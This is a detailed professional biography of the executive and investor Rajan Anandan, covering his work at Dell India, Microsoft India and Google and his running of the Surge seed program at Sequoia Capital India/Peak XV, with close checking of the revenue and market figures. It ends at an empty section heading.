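# Rajan Anandan: a professional biography

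## Education, consulting, and running Dell and Microsoft in India, to 2010

Rajan Anandan is a Sri Lankan-born technology executive and investor. He ran the Indian businesses of Dell, Microsoft and Google in turn, and since 2019 he has worked at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital India, now called Peak XV Partners.

| Years | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| about 1992 to 2003 | McKinsey & Company | Consultant, later partner in Chicago |
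| 2003 to 2006 | Dell | Several posts, among them executive assistant to Michael Dell |
| 2006 to 2008 | Dell India | Vice president and country general manager |
| September 2008 to August 2010 | Microsoft India | Managing director, sales, marketing and services |
| February 2011 to 2019 | Google | Head of India, later of Southeast Asia as well |
| 2019 to the present | Sequoia Capital India, now Peak XV Partners | Managing director |

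Dell India, Microsoft India and Google India are country subsidiaries, local companies through which a multinational sells and operates in one country. Head office usually designs the products and sets the budget, so the head of a subsidiary is mainly responsible for sales. In the table, "managing director" means the executive who runs the company or its sales arm at a country subsidiary, but one of several senior investors at Peak XV. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for shares. An angel investor invests their own money, generally earlier and in smaller amounts. Anandan was an angel investor for years before he joined a venture capital firm.

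### Engineering degrees and McKinsey

Anandan grew up in Sri Lanka, half Sinhalese and half Tamil, during decades of violence between the two communities. His father died when he was a teenager. According to Microsoft's 2008 announcement of his appointment, carried by the technology news site CIOL, he studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has a master's degree in manufacturing systems engineering from Stanford.

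In Peak XV's *Rajan Anandan*, a short account on his employer's website, Anandan writes that he dreamed of building cars at Ford, but Ford did not hire international students, so he joined the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Microsoft, he had spent "over 16 years" at McKinsey and Dell by 2008, which means he started at McKinsey in about 1992. He became a partner in Chicago, according to Google's later announcement in Adgully's *Rajan Anandan to lead Google India*.

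In 2003 he moved to Dell, then one of the world's two largest computer makers. He held posts in Dell International Services, which handled customer support and back-office work, and was for a time executive assistant to the founder, Michael Dell. In large American companies that job usually goes to a rising manager on a temporary assignment in the chief executive's office. Business Standard's *BS People* (2011) counted him among the few at Dell who had worked with the founder in this way.

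### Building Dell India

Anandan began leading Dell's Indian business in May 2006, according to a Dell release in Business Standard, *Dell India names Sameer Garde country GM* (2008). He took over a small operation that sold to large organisations. Bhandari and Suneja write in *To each his own* that its first customers were about 140 global companies that Dell already supplied elsewhere. In the year to March 2006, it sold 159,940 desktops and 42,085 notebooks in India, according to *PCs & Notebooks* in the Indian trade magazine Dataquest. That was a little over 4% of the market.

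*How Dell conquered India* (Prasad, 2011), a Fortune feature that relies heavily on interviews with Dell's own managers, gives the most detailed account of what came next. Anandan set a target of $1 billion in yearly revenue within three years, which he thought would put Dell first in the market. He said Dell China had taken five or six years to reach that figure. He had no blueprint from head office, and within six months he had assembled a "billion dollar core team". Some members came from the rivals HP and IBM, and others came from consumer companies: Hindustan Unilever (soap and packaged goods), Whirlpool (appliances) and Airtel (mobile service).

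One of the Whirlpool recruits, M.R. Sundaresan, built the factory. Until then, Dell shipped computers to Indian customers from Penang, Malaysia, and delivery could take a month. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Dell Starts Production in India*, Dell also paid higher duties than rivals with local plants because it imported fully assembled machines. Dell chose a site at Sriperumbudur, near Chennai, in September 2006 and started work three months later. On 30 July 2007, Anandan handed the first machine to the outsourcing company Infosys. Voice&Data's *Dell Begins Desktop Production in Sriperumbudur* (2007) put the planned investment at about $30 million over five years and the initial capacity at 400,000 desktops a year. Construction took eight months, compared with the 12 to 18 that Prasad gives as normal for a plant of that size. The wait for a computer fell to less than eight days.

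The plant assembled computers from mostly imported parts. Dell had used only 8 to 10 of its 50 acres and reserved the rest for its component suppliers, but Bhandari and Suneja found that none had come by October 2008.

Dell also had to work out how to sell to people who could not, or would not, buy a computer online. Its business depended on building each machine only after a customer ordered it. Suppliers held the parts until then, so Dell carried almost no stock. Its rivals in India built machines in advance and sold them through distributors. Lenovo, for instance, sold to a national distributor, which sold to regional distributors, which sold to shops. Every layer wanted a margin and credit, and dealers with too much stock cut prices. To supply such a chain, Dell would have had to guess demand and build machines before customers ordered them.

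It borrowed from the insurance trade instead. An insurance agent owns no stock of policies; the agent explains the product, takes the order and earns money on the sale. Dell divided India among 35 master sales affiliates, and under them thousands of registered individuals took machines to customers' doors to show them. It also opened 38 exclusive stores and placed counters in retail chains such as Croma and eZone. The affiliates held the franchises for these outlets, where people could handle a computer before they ordered one. Dell then built the machine and delivered it. The arrangement depended on the factory, because a customer who has just tried a laptop in a shop may accept a week's wait but is unlikely to accept a month's. (Dell did not stick to the principle everywhere. Some shops carried its machines for immediate sale.)

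Prasad's account combines several years, so Anandan's part in this is less clear than it suggests. Sameer Garde, whom Dell named as Anandan's successor on 5 June 2008, told CIOL in the middle of that year that Dell had sold only online or directly until April. In October 2008 Dell had four Croma counters and about 600 outside firms taking orders. Early in 2010, Business Today's *The rise and rise of Dell* (2010) reported 5,000 partners across more than 300 towns. The target, the team, the plant and the first move into consumer sales therefore date from Anandan's two years, but the sales network approached its full size only under Garde, who had helped draw up the original plan.

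Head office was moving in the same direction. Michael Dell returned as chief executive in January 2007 and made consumers, notebooks and emerging countries priorities for the whole company. He told Sachitanand in *Dell's designs* that the company had gone from no stores to 13,000 worldwide in a year. A different country manager would probably have had to open shops in India too, so the insurance-agent scheme is more distinctive than the shops.

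### What the Dell figures can bear

Most biographical notes on Anandan credit him with increasing Dell India's revenue from $250 million to over $800 million. *BS People* gives the starting figure as $200 million. Reaching $800 million in two years would require annual growth of about 79% from $250 million, or 100% from $200 million. Over the full 25 months from May 2006 to June 2008, the rates are about 75% and 95%.

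An outside estimate supports the slower version. In its ranking for 2007-08, Dataquest put Dell India's revenue at Rs 2,000 crore in the year to March 2007, up 66%, and Rs 3,200 crore the year after, up 60% (a crore is ten million). Those figures imply revenue of about Rs 1,200 crore in the year before Anandan arrived, or some $270 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly Rs 44 to the dollar. At the early 2008 rate of about Rs 40 to the dollar, Rs 3,200 crore was $800 million. The start and end figures therefore match the usual claim fairly well, but part of the dollar growth came from the rupee's rise, and in rupees the business grew by about 63% a year.

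None of these figures are from audited accounts. Rediff's *India is fastest growing market for Dell* (2007) noted that Dell did not disclose its Indian revenue in late 2007. When companies withhold figures, Dataquest estimates them from distributors, customers and competitors. But in March 2008 Dell reported Indian revenue of $700 million for the year to 31 January, up 60%, according to Business Standard's *Dell revenues to touch Rs 2,800 cr* (2008), which is consistent with the estimate.

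The market was also growing fast. Dataquest's *Top View* reported that sales of desktops and notebooks in India rose 37% by value in 2007-08, so Dell's 60% growth was well above the market's but not out of proportion to it. The first year's gains came before the factory or the affiliates existed. Dell's desktop sales rose 47.5% in the year to March 2007, in a market up 10.7%. Dataquest's *Desktops* attributed this to Dell's hold on the outsourcing industry, which was hiring quickly and needed a computer for every desk. By Anandan's own figure, consumer sales were a Rs 800 crore business by the second half of 2008, which was large for a business 18 months old but still only a fifth or a quarter of total sales.

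Prasad's Fortune feature reports that Dell sold "just 79,244 laptops and desktops" in India in 2007, but this cannot be its total sales for the year. Dataquest counted 235,967 desktops alone in the year to March 2007. The figure also doesn't fit the 7% market share that Infopackets' *Dude, India's Got A Dell!* reported secondhand shortly before the plant opened. Seven percent of the 6.3 million computers sold in India that year would be about 440,000, whereas 79,244 would be 1.3%.

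The small figure probably covers consumer sales only. Prasad sets it beside HP's sales to consumers, whom Dell had only begun to target that year. It could also cover a single quarter. Bhandari and Suneja give Dell 5.3% of the market in April to June 2007. Domain-b's *Indians increase preference for laptops* (2008) puts the 2007 total at 6.5 million machines, so 5.3% of an average quarter would be about 86,000. The 7% looks too high for the whole market. It may leave out the unbranded machines that small workshops put together, which made up about a third of desktops. Dell's share of branded desktops was 6.4% in 2005-06 and 8.0% in 2006-07.

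The change in Dell's market share over Anandan's whole term is better evidence of his record. The share rose from a little over 4% in the year before he arrived to 9.0% in the quarter he left, when Dell was third behind HP and the Indian company HCL.

Dell India reached neither of Anandan's goals while he was there. Sachitanand reported in 2008 that the company had already crossed $1 billion in revenue, but the introduction to the same article describes it as still "set to" do so. Dataquest later reported revenue of Rs 4,266 crore for the year to March 2009, about $918 million at the magazine's exchange rate. Business Today dates the milestone to calendar 2009, while Prasad dates it to the financial year 2009-10, a year late because of the downturn. At the end of 2009 Dell led in notebooks and was second overall. It took first place overall in the third quarter of 2010, more than two years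 into Garde's tenure, with 15.3% of the market to HP's 14.7%.

In August 2008 Diptarup Chakraborti, who followed the industry for the research firm Gartner, called Anandan "one of the biggest reasons for the way Dell is perceived in India". In 2011 Chakraborti told Prasad that Dell had reorganised itself for markets like India but had also benefited from its competitors' problems. The two assessments differ but can both be true, and the second explains why Dell reached first place when it did.

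### Microsoft India, 2008 to 2010

When Anandan left Dell, he said he would return to the United States to pursue plans outside the company. Two months later, Microsoft hired him in India. Rediff's *Ex-Dell chief named Microsoft India MD* (2008) reported that he would replace Neelam Dhawan, who had left to run HP's Indian business. He started on 1 September 2008, was responsible for sales, marketing and services, and reported to Ravi Venkatesan, the chairman of Microsoft India.

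Anandan ran the commercial side of Microsoft in India, though later summaries of his career can give the impression that he headed all of the company's operations there. Microsoft had more than 5,000 employees in India in six business units, including a research laboratory in Bangalore and a large software development centre in Hyderabad. By the spring of 2009, a joint managing director, Hemant Sachdev, ran the consumer and online business.

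Chakraborti said Anandan should get more Indians to own computers and reduce piracy. Microsoft needed both because it earns nothing from a new computer if the owner runs a pirated copy of Windows. India had 36 computers for every 1,000 people at the time, compared with 108 in China. Sachitanand (2009), in *Beyond Windows*, cited an industry estimate that 69% of software in India was pirated, down from 74% four years earlier. Dealers cited in the article thought the rate for popular Microsoft products was closer to 85 or 90%. "Piracy is the one challenge that keeps me awake at night," Anandan told the magazine.

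Microsoft responded by making legal software cheaper and looking for buyers outside the big cities. It sold low-cost starter editions of its products and considered charging by the month or by use. It was expanding from 10 cities to nearly 30, with the top 300 towns as the eventual goal, and it courted small firms, of which only 1.7 million out of 8 million had a computer. Much of this began before Anandan arrived. A knitwear maker in the textile town of Tirupur, the article's main example, had first met Microsoft's staff in 2006. Anandan argued that Microsoft's business-management software cost 30 to 50% less to own than its rivals' and took half the time to install. The German company SAP disputed the claim about installation time. Bharat Goenka, founder of the Indian accounting-software maker Tally, thought Microsoft's effort, with a sales team of 30, was too small for a country of India's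 size.

The claim usually made about these two years is that Microsoft India became the company's best-performing subsidiary among large emerging markets in 2009. Business Standard included it, without giving a source, in a profile on 7 January 2011, months after Anandan had left Microsoft. Google's announcement of his next job, which The Windows Club published that month, put it in grander terms, saying the subsidiary "was recognized as the Number 1 subsidiary" among China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, Turkey, South Africa and India. Neither text identifies who gave this recognition or whether it was based on growth, profit or performance against a target. The most likely source is an internal Microsoft ranking that reached the press through Anandan's own biography, and the claim can't be checked without knowing the measure used.

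The revenue figures give the claim little support. Microsoft India expected revenue of about Rs 3,800 crore in the year to March 2009, according to Sachitanand. Dataquest reported Rs 3,298 crore for that year, a rise of 1% in rupees but a drop of more than a tenth in dollars, because the rupee fell sharply over the same months. Anandan was there for seven of the twelve months, including the worst of the financial crisis, and Dataquest listed Microsoft among the companies that had "a year to forget". India could still have come first if the other six countries did worse or if business recovered later in 2009, but the ranking is poor evidence that sales grew quickly under him.

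Anandan left Microsoft India in August 2010. Business Standard's *Microsoft India chairman Ravi Venkatesan resigns* (2011) recorded that he was the first of three senior people to leave within a year, followed by the head of the development centre and then Venkatesan. Anandan cited no grievance. "Microsoft was a great company," he said in the January 2011 profile. "Change is good. You can't run the same business for ever." He was travelling, seeing his family and investing his own money in startups, and he thought he might become an entrepreneur himself.

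## Angel investing, Google and the internet industry association, 2010 to 2019

### Investing his own money

Anandan had been investing in young Indian companies for four years when he left Microsoft. He told Business Standard in January 2011 that he had been an angel investor in the United States in the 1990s and had started in India in 2006, the year he came to run Dell there. He invested sometimes alone and sometimes with other members of the Indian Angel Network, which began in 2005 with 130 members.

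By January 2011, Anandan had invested in 17 companies, six of them in the previous six months. His investments ranged from 1.5 million to 10 million rupees, roughly $33,000 to $220,000 at the time, and he brought in other investors for larger amounts. About a third of the companies were still at the planning stage, and a few of these had a product but no revenue.

His first Indian investment was authorGEN, a Chandigarh company that ran an online teaching platform called WiZiQ. In 2008 the education company Educomp bought 51% of authorGEN for $8.7 million, and Anandan sold his shares. The price implies that the whole company was worth about $17 million, but Business Standard did not report the size of his stake or what he made on it. He later backed a spin-off from the same founders. He also invested in Druva, a backup-software company in Pune, because he liked the team, although he knew the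 competition was tough. By early 2011 Druva had NASA as a customer and had raised money from Sequoia Capital, whose Indian arm hired Anandan eight years later.

He kept investing while he worked at Google. According to exchange4media's *Three factors that shaped Rajan Anandan's decision to exit Google* (2019), he had backed more than 45 companies by April 2019, including the cybersecurity firm Lucideus and the matchmaking app Inclov. In 2016 he joined BOV Capital, a venture capital fund for early-stage startups in Sri Lanka. He also headed the Delhi chapter of The Indus Entrepreneurs (TiE), a non-profit organisation that helps startups raise money and make contacts. Neither exchange4media nor Business Standard reported how his investments performed overall.

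### Head of sales at Google India

Google hired Anandan as vice president for sales and operations and head of its India region, the news agency PTI reported on 12 January 2011 in Governance Now's *Former Microsoft India MD Rajan Anandan to join Google* (2011). Some later profiles wrongly date the appointment to August 2011. Anandan took over from Shailesh Rao, who had been running Indian sales alongside a regional job. Google had close to 2,000 people in India at the time.

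Google later added Southeast Asia to his territory, though the exact date is unclear. BestMediaInfo's *LinkedIn's Nishant Rao takes over as IAMAI Chairman* (May 2015) still listed him as "Managing Director, Google India". A PTI report in Firstpost, *Rajan Anandan, head of Google India ...* (2017), listed him as vice president for South East Asia and India.

Anandan kept the same kind of job after Google added Southeast Asia to his territory. A later biography from IIIT-Delhi, an engineering institute, still describes him as responsible for "Sales and Operations", which mostly meant selling advertising. In Impact's *The Google India Story*, for instance, he discussed Google's display advertising in India, which had doubled in a year while the industry's grew by 40%.

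Other people built Google's products for India. Walt (2019), in *Google's Hope and Dreams In India*, a Fortune feature that quotes Anandan at length, credits the Indian versions of Google's software to its engineers and to a product team called Next Billion Users. Google formed the team in 2015, and Caesar Sengupta ran it from Singapore. Its work included a version of Google Maps that gave directions by landmark, because thousands of Indian roads have no official name. Engineers in California designed keyboards for Indian languages that nobody had typed on a phone before. The Next Web's *Google's India lead, Rajan Anandan, is leaving the company* (2019) lists the payments app Google Pay, free Wi-Fi at railway stations and the revival of Android One, a phone program, as projects he was "in charge of or involved in", but this wording does not make clear how much he contributed to each.

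Google India's revenue is the closest available measure of his own organisation's work. It rose from Rs 3,050 crore in the year to March 2014 to Rs 4,108 crore the year after, according to Business Insider India's *Google Alphabet India sees 35% hike in yearly revenue*. The article also reported that the business had doubled in two years, which implies revenue of about Rs 2,000 crore in 2012-13, his second full financial year. Revenue reached Rs 9,338 crore in 2017-18, according to company filings cited in The Free Press Journal's *Google India revenue rises 29 percent*. It grew about 32% a year over the four years from 2013-14.

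In his last year, Google India's reported revenue fell by more than half, to Rs 4,147 crore, but only because the accounting rules changed. Google India sells advertising space that it buys from a sister company, Google Asia Pacific. It used to count the full sale price as revenue, but from April 2018 it counted only its margin because the sister company controls the advertising platform, according to a filing quoted in exchange4media's *Google India's revenue drops 56% due to change in accounting standards*. Before that adjustment, advertising sales for the year were Rs 9,203 crore, according to Entrackr, an Indian business news site. Advertising had brought in some Rs 6,400 crore the year before, about 69% of revenue, so advertising sales probably rose by around 40% that year.

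In 2018-19 the company earned close to Rs 2,900 crore of its revenue by providing services to Google companies in the United States and Ireland, which had little to do with a sales chief's performance. India also remained a small market for Google. Analysts whom Walt cites put annual revenue there at $1.3 billion, about 1% of Google's total.

### Google's programs and the price of data

When Google hired Anandan, it said the number of Indian internet users was growing by 50% a year but did not give a total. Only about 28 million Indians owned a smartphone in 2011. India's internet trade body counted more than 300 million internet users in May 2015 and more than 400 million in May 2017. Walt gives 390 million for early 2019, twice as many as in 2016. The figures conflict, probably because Walt counts only active users, but both show very fast growth.

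Google ran several programs to bring more Indians online. The best known was Internet Saathi (*saathi* is Hindi for friend), which it started in 2015 with the philanthropic organisation Tata Trusts. The partners recruited about 60,000 women to teach other women in their own and nearby villages. Google trained the teachers and gave each a smartphone, and Tata paid them a stipend, about $40 a month according to one of them. By early 2019 the program covered more than 200,000 villages and, by Google's own count, had trained about 22 million people in basic skills such as making a WhatsApp call or paying a bill online. That is about 370 people per teacher, which is plausible, since one teacher Walt met expected to reach 1,200. Walt doesn't say whose idea the program was.

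The Next Web connects Anandan with the railway Wi-Fi, which had reached 400 stations. A porter in Kochi told Walt he had used it to download sample papers for his wife's civil service exam, which she passed. Google also had a commercial interest in the service because it could show advertisements on the login page. Anandan described the whole Indian effort as an investment for "the next 10 to 15 years" and said real profits were a long way off.

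Cheap mobile data probably did far more than these programs to bring Indians online. Reliance Industries, India's largest conglomerate, spent more than $30 billion on a mobile network, Jio, and launched it in September 2016 with six months of free data. Jio signed up 100 million subscribers in those six months and had 250 million after two years. Its rivals had to cut their prices, and the price of a gigabyte of data fell from about $4.50 to 15 cents. The government also helped by cancelling most of India's banknotes in 2016, which pushed millions of people towards digital payments. Google launched its Indian payments app the following year, and by early 2019 about 40 million people used it every month.

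Google India's revenue grew by 35% in 2014-15, before Jio, by about a third a year over the next two years, and by 29% in 2017-18. Faster growth appears only in the advertising sales of 2018-19. One likely reason revenue lagged behind user growth is that the new users had less money to spend and were worth less to advertisers. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian technology news site MediaNama, told Walt that India would supply the next billion users but not substantial revenue for the time being. Cheap data therefore explains much of the growth in users during Anandan's tenure but less of the growth in sales.

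### The 2018 competition decision

The main regulatory dispute of these years was about search. In 2012 the Indian matchmaking site Matrimony.com and a consumer group, the Consumer Unity & Trust Society, complained to the Competition Commission of India, the national antitrust regulator, that Google was manipulating search results to favour its own services. On 8 February 2018 the Commission ruled four to two that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it Rs 135.86 crore, about $21 million. According to Business Standard's *CCI slaps Rs 136 crore penalty on Google*, this was 5% of Google's average revenue from India over the financial years 2013 to 2015.

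The Commission held that Google gave itself an unfair advantage over competing travel sites by showing a box of flight information on its results page with a link to its own flight-search page. Another finding concerned the contracts Google negotiated individually with some of the larger websites that put a Google search box on their pages. These contracts barred the sites from also using search technology that was "same or substantially similar" to Google's.

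Google argued that it had very few such contracts and that any website could choose its standard online contract, which had no such ban. The Competition Commission of India rejected this argument in its *Matrimony.com vs Google CCI order* (2018). It held that the contracts brought in substantial business, and that two or three years of exclusivity kept rival search engines from reaching the size they needed to compete.

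The Commission cleared Google on much of the rest. Its investigators had also objected that vague wording in the standard contracts might let Google impose exclusivity, but the Commission dismissed this as speculation. It also accepted Google's advertising contracts, noting that one partner site showed four advertisements from Microsoft's Bing alongside two from Google. Google's spokesperson said the company was reviewing "the narrow concerns" in the decision and had complied with the law on most issues. That was accurate by number of issues, but the Commission still found that Google had abused its dominance.

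Google appealed parts of the decision, and Matrimony.com appealed because it thought the fine was too small, according to The Quint's *Google Appeals Against Rs 136 Cr Fine by CCI For 'Search Bias'*. On 27 April 2018 the appeal tribunal agreed to hear Google's case and ordered it to deposit 10% of the fine. Competition Policy International's *India* reported that Google also had to keep a notice in the flight box telling users that the link led to Google's own page. The appeals were still pending in March 2020, when the tribunal postponed the hearing again, according to its order in *Matrimony.com Ltd. Vs CCI & Ors* (2020). It is unclear whether the tribunal ever ruled on them.

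Anandan ran Google India, one of three Google companies named in the complaints, throughout the case. He was a sales chief, and designing the flight box was not part of his job. The contracts with Indian websites were more closely related to his work, but nothing on record shows who set their terms.

### The trade association and zero rating

Anandan twice chaired the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), the trade body of India's internet companies. Online publishers founded it in 2004, and by 2013 it had more than 130 Indian and multinational members. Every two years, the members elect a governing council and chairman in the same election, with one vote each.

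His first term began in 2013, when he succeeded Hitesh Oberoi of the Indian internet company Info Edge. Kirthiga Reddy of Facebook India became vice-chairman. Anandan told afaqs!, an Indian marketing news site, that the association would work more closely with the government to secure "balanced growth" and a wider base of users.

His second term began in May 2017 with more specific aims. According to the association, only 156 million of the 906 million people in rural India used the internet, and Indian languages made up less than 0.1% of web content. The new council promised to work on both problems and to support startups. These aims served the public and also suited Google, which was already training rural women and adding Indian languages to its products. Anandan was still chairman when he left Google in 2019.

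The association's best-known dispute of the period came between his two terms and concerned zero rating, in which a phone company lets customers use chosen apps or sites without the data counting towards their bill. Facebook's Internet.org program offered people in India free access to selected sites. Phone companies argued that such offers helped poor people get online. Critics replied that they favoured the chosen sites over their competitors and broke with net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. According to Techdirt's *Google Backs Off Zero Rating In India* (2015), Google had been planning its own zero-rating scheme but backed away that May after the public outcry over Facebook's.

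In July 2015 a committee of India's Department of Telecommunications published a report on net neutrality. The committee warned against letting content companies act as gatekeepers to the internet and singled out Facebook. The department asked for comments by 20 August, and IAMAI drafted a reply that dealt with zero rating.

MediaNama then obtained emails from the association's government relations committee. Pahwa's article *Google joins Facebook in trying to prevent IAMAI ...*, reposted by Vega, reported that Vineeta Dixit of Google's public policy team had pressed the committee to remove every mention of zero rating, arguing that the members had reached no consensus. "We would like to register strong protest against this formulation," one email read, as quoted in Techdirt's *Google Lobbied Against Real Net Neutrality In India*. Google did not answer MediaNama's questions. Techdirt also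 wrote that Google had pushed India's phone companies to support zero rating, but in the email it quotes, Google asked the trade association only for a deletion.

The request failed. IAMAI told the government that it "clearly and unambiguously" opposed all zero-rated plans because they would limit competition and let phone companies favour some services over others. (The headline of domain-b's *IAMAI opposes zero-rate plans under Google's pressure in submission to DoT* (2015) gets this backwards, as the article itself shows.) In 2016 the telecom regulator banned discriminatory pricing of data.

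Anandan was no longer chairman at the time. Nishant Rao of LinkedIn had replaced him on 8 May 2015 and held the post until January 2016, when Kunal Shah of the payments company FreeCharge took over, according to Campaign India's *Kunal Shah is new IAMAI chairman* (2016). Anandan was running Google India in August 2015, but neither Techdirt nor the passages of Pahwa's article that other sites reprinted connect him with Dixit's emails. There is no basis for saying he ordered the request or knew of it.

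### Leaving Google

Google announced Anandan's departure on 2 April 2019, and Sequoia Capital India said the same day that he would join the firm. He stayed at Google until the end of the month. Vikas Agnihotri, who ran sales in India, took charge there in the interim, according to VentureBeat's *Google's head of Southeast Asia and India is leaving the company* (2019).

The next day exchange4media, citing unnamed sources, gave three reasons for his exit. His former boss Karim Temsamani, with whom he got on well, had left as Google's president for Asia-Pacific in 2018. Anandan wanted to spend more time on startups. He had also been a leading candidate for Temsamani's job, which had gone a few weeks earlier to Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's business in China and Korea. Anandan, Temsamani and Beaumont had not commented when the article appeared.

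Anandan gave no reason for leaving in his statement on Twitter. He wrote of "8 amazing years", 850 million internet users across India and Southeast Asia and "many billions of revenue", and said he had "loved every minute". Beaumont, speaking for Google, thanked him for his "huge contribution". Departure statements seldom mention a lost promotion, so these neither confirm the report that he was passed over nor count much against it. The timing is consistent with the report, but the claim rests on a single outlet's anonymous sources. Sequoia announced his hiring the same day, so he must already have been talking to the firm, possibly before Google chose Beaumont.

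## Sequoia Capital India, Surge and Peak XV Partners, 2019 to 2026

On 24 January 2019, Sequoia Capital India, the Indian and Southeast Asian arm of Silicon Valley's Sequoia Capital, announced Surge, a program offering seed money and training to groups of early startups. The announcement, Peak XV's *Introducing Surge*, lists Anandan, then still at Google, among the executives who had agreed to mentor founders.

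Shailendra Singh, who led the firm, announced on 2 April that Anandan was joining its six managing directors. In *Sequoia India & SEA welcomes Rajan Anandan to the leadership team* (2019), Singh wrote that Anandan's task was to develop Surge into the world's leading program of its kind, serving as investment adviser and mentor to its founders.

His exact starting date is uncertain, but his last month at Google was April, so he cannot have started before May. Some profiles give August 2019, which is plausible because it allows for a three-month break and falls just before the second Surge group, planned for September. Even if he started in May, he came too late to choose the first group. Its 17 startups began in March, and TechCrunch named them in April.

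### How Surge works

Sequoia justified Surge by arguing that Indian founders raised too little money in too many rounds. In Twitter polls the firm ran in November 2018, 78% of respondents thought a typical Indian seed round was under 5 crore rupees. Half thought founders had sold more than a quarter of their company by the time they reached a sizeable Series A, the first large round after the seed stage. Twitter polls are weak evidence. Sequoia's remedy was to give founders one larger cheque at the start, so that they could hire people and build a product before raising money again.

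The terms have changed since then. The current ones below come from Peak XV's *Surge FAQs*, as they stood in June 2026.

| | At launch, January 2019 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for each company | $1.5 million | Up to $3 million |
| Size of a group | 10 to 20 companies | Usually 10 to 20, sometimes more |
| Length | Four months | 16 weeks |
| Teaching | Five modules across China, India, Silicon Valley and Singapore | Three or four days in person at the start and end, with online sessions every Thursday between |
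| Program fee | Planned, but waived for the first group | None |

The firm soon replaced the fixed $1.5 million with a range of $1 million to $2 million. In June 2022 it raised the maximum to $3 million and dropped the minimum, according to Peak XV's *Surge Extends Seed Funding Range up to $3 Million* (2022). A founder with only an idea could then take $300,000 to $500,000 and sell a smaller stake in the company.

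Founders can apply before launching a product or registering a company, though they must register one to receive the money. Most are based in India, Southeast Asia or Australia, or build for those markets. Peak XV advertises an acceptance rate of 0.4%, which would mean about 4,500 applications for a group of 18.

The sessions cover product, engineering, sales, marketing, company culture and fundraising. Every startup has an investment adviser, who sets goals with the founders for the 16 weeks and follows their progress. The adviser can call on the firm's specialists in areas such as recruiting and law. Surge takes no board seat. About 80% of its companies have other investors.

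The firm holds an annual UpSurge, a week of meetings between Surge founders and outside investors. Peak XV can also invest again in Surge companies from its larger funds. It did so in August 2026 with Arintra, a healthcare AI company on Surge's list, according to VCCircle's *Peak XV Partners doubles down on AI healthcare startup* (2026).

Surge looks for a strong founding team, a large market and, if the product is already out, early signs that customers love it. On his Peak XV profile, Anandan says he wants founders who "think big, stay humble, and remain intensely curious", who learn quickly and who know their users and market deeply, which investors call founder-market fit. He also wants them to admit when they don't know an answer or haven't yet made something people want, and to aim for a billion dollars in revenue.

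He considers storytelling essential at the seed stage "because there is not enough data". He is right that data is scarce, but this criterion also favours people who pitch well. Most of these criteria are matters of judgment, so an outsider could not use them to predict which applicants Surge will accept.

### A seed investment, worked through

At launch, Sequoia expected to value most Surge companies in the high single-digit to high-teen millions of dollars before its investment. The following example uses invented figures within that range.

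Suppose Surge invests $1.5 million in a startup that both sides agree is worth $13.5 million beforehand. The company is then worth $15 million, and Surge owns 1.5 ÷ 15, or 10%. The valuation greatly affects how much of the company the founders give up. The same investment would give Surge about 16% if the startup were valued at $8 million beforehand, and just under 8% at $18 million.

A year and a half later, the startup raises $8 million from other investors, who value it at $32 million before their investment and $40 million after. They receive new shares equal to 20% of the company. Each existing shareholder's percentage falls by a fifth, so Surge's 10% becomes 8%. On paper, that 8% is worth $3.2 million, more than twice what Surge paid. To stay at 10%, the firm would have to buy $800,000 of the new shares.

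None of this is cash yet. If the startup later struggles and sells itself for $10 million, an 8% share of the price is $800,000, and Surge has lost almost half its money. (Real deals are messier. Companies set shares aside for employees, and investors often negotiate a right to get their money back before the founders are paid.)

### What Surge has to show

Most of what is public about Surge's results comes from the firm itself.

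| Date | Groups | Startups | Money raised after Surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 6 | 112 | Over $1.5 billion |
| October 2023 | 9 | Over 140 | Over $2 billion |
| September 2025 | 11 | Over 170 | Over $3 billion |

The 2022 figures come from the announcement of the higher ceiling, the 2023 figures from a statement published in Entrepreneur, and the 2025 figures from a press release by Peak XV (2025). A twelfth group of 18 startups, online by June 2026, brings the total to about 190. The firm planned two groups a year but has run about one a year since 2023.

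Follow-on funding, the money companies raise after Surge, shows that other investors wanted to buy in, but it does not measure returns. In the example above, the $8 million round would count in full towards this total even if the company later sold for less than Surge's valuation. The total also depends on the market. Surge companies raised about $1.5 billion in the 39 months to June 2022, a period that was mostly a startup boom. They raised about the same in the next 39 months, although there were 50% more companies.

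By June 2022, over 60% of the startups in Surge's first four groups had raised a Series A. In 2025, the ten largest Surge companies had combined annual revenue of more than $1 billion. That is a substantial result for companies at most six years out of the program, but the figure covers only ten of more than 170 startups and doesn't measure profit.

The founders whom Peak XV brings back to teach suggest which companies it regards as successes. They include the founders of Airalo, which sells mobile data plans for travellers, the video-editing company InVideo and the skincare brand Minimalist. In January 2025 Hindustan Unilever announced that it would buy 90.5% of Minimalist, in a deal that valued the company at nearly Rs 3,000 crore. By contrast, Doubtnut, a homework-help app from the first group, sold itself to the coaching company Allen in late 2023, reportedly for about $10 million, after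 raising several times that from investors.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Anandan's work. He has been the program's public face since 2019 and presents its advice to applicants on video. But by 2022 the Surge team had more than 30 members, and each company had its own adviser. The firm also committed more money to the program than it first planned. It had expected to invest a little over $100 million through Surge in four or five years, according to Inc42's *Sequoia Rolls Out Applications For Its Accelerator Programme Surge 02*. In March 2021 it announced a $195 million seed fund for the program, according to Singh's *Sequoia Capital India announces new $195M seed fund* (2021).

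### Governance failures in the portfolio

Several of the firm's larger investments ran into trouble in 2022 and 2023. The payments company BharatPe broke with a co-founder in March 2022 and accused him of misusing company money. Two months later Zilingo, a Singapore company that supplied the fashion trade, dismissed its chief executive after an inquiry into its accounts. The co-founder and the chief executive both denied wrongdoing. In January 2023 a co-founder of the car-repair startup GoMechanic admitted to errors in its financial reporting, and its main investors, including Sequoia, appointed an outside firm to investigate.

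Sequoia Capital India had publicly acknowledged in April 2022 that some founders in its portfolio were under investigation. It promised to help startups improve their controls and said it would act firmly against deliberate misconduct. GoMechanic's admission came nine months later, although the misreporting may have begun well before the promise.

In June 2023, Deloitte resigned as auditor of the education company Byju's, and the directors who represented three of Byju's investors resigned too. One of those directors was GV Ravishankar, another managing director at Anandan's firm.

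Most of these companies did not come through Surge. Sequoia had invested in BharatPe, Zilingo and Byju's before the program began, and GoMechanic does not seem to have been part of it either. Anandan's job was the seed program, and his place in the firm's leadership does not show that he handled any of these investments.

### The split from Sequoia

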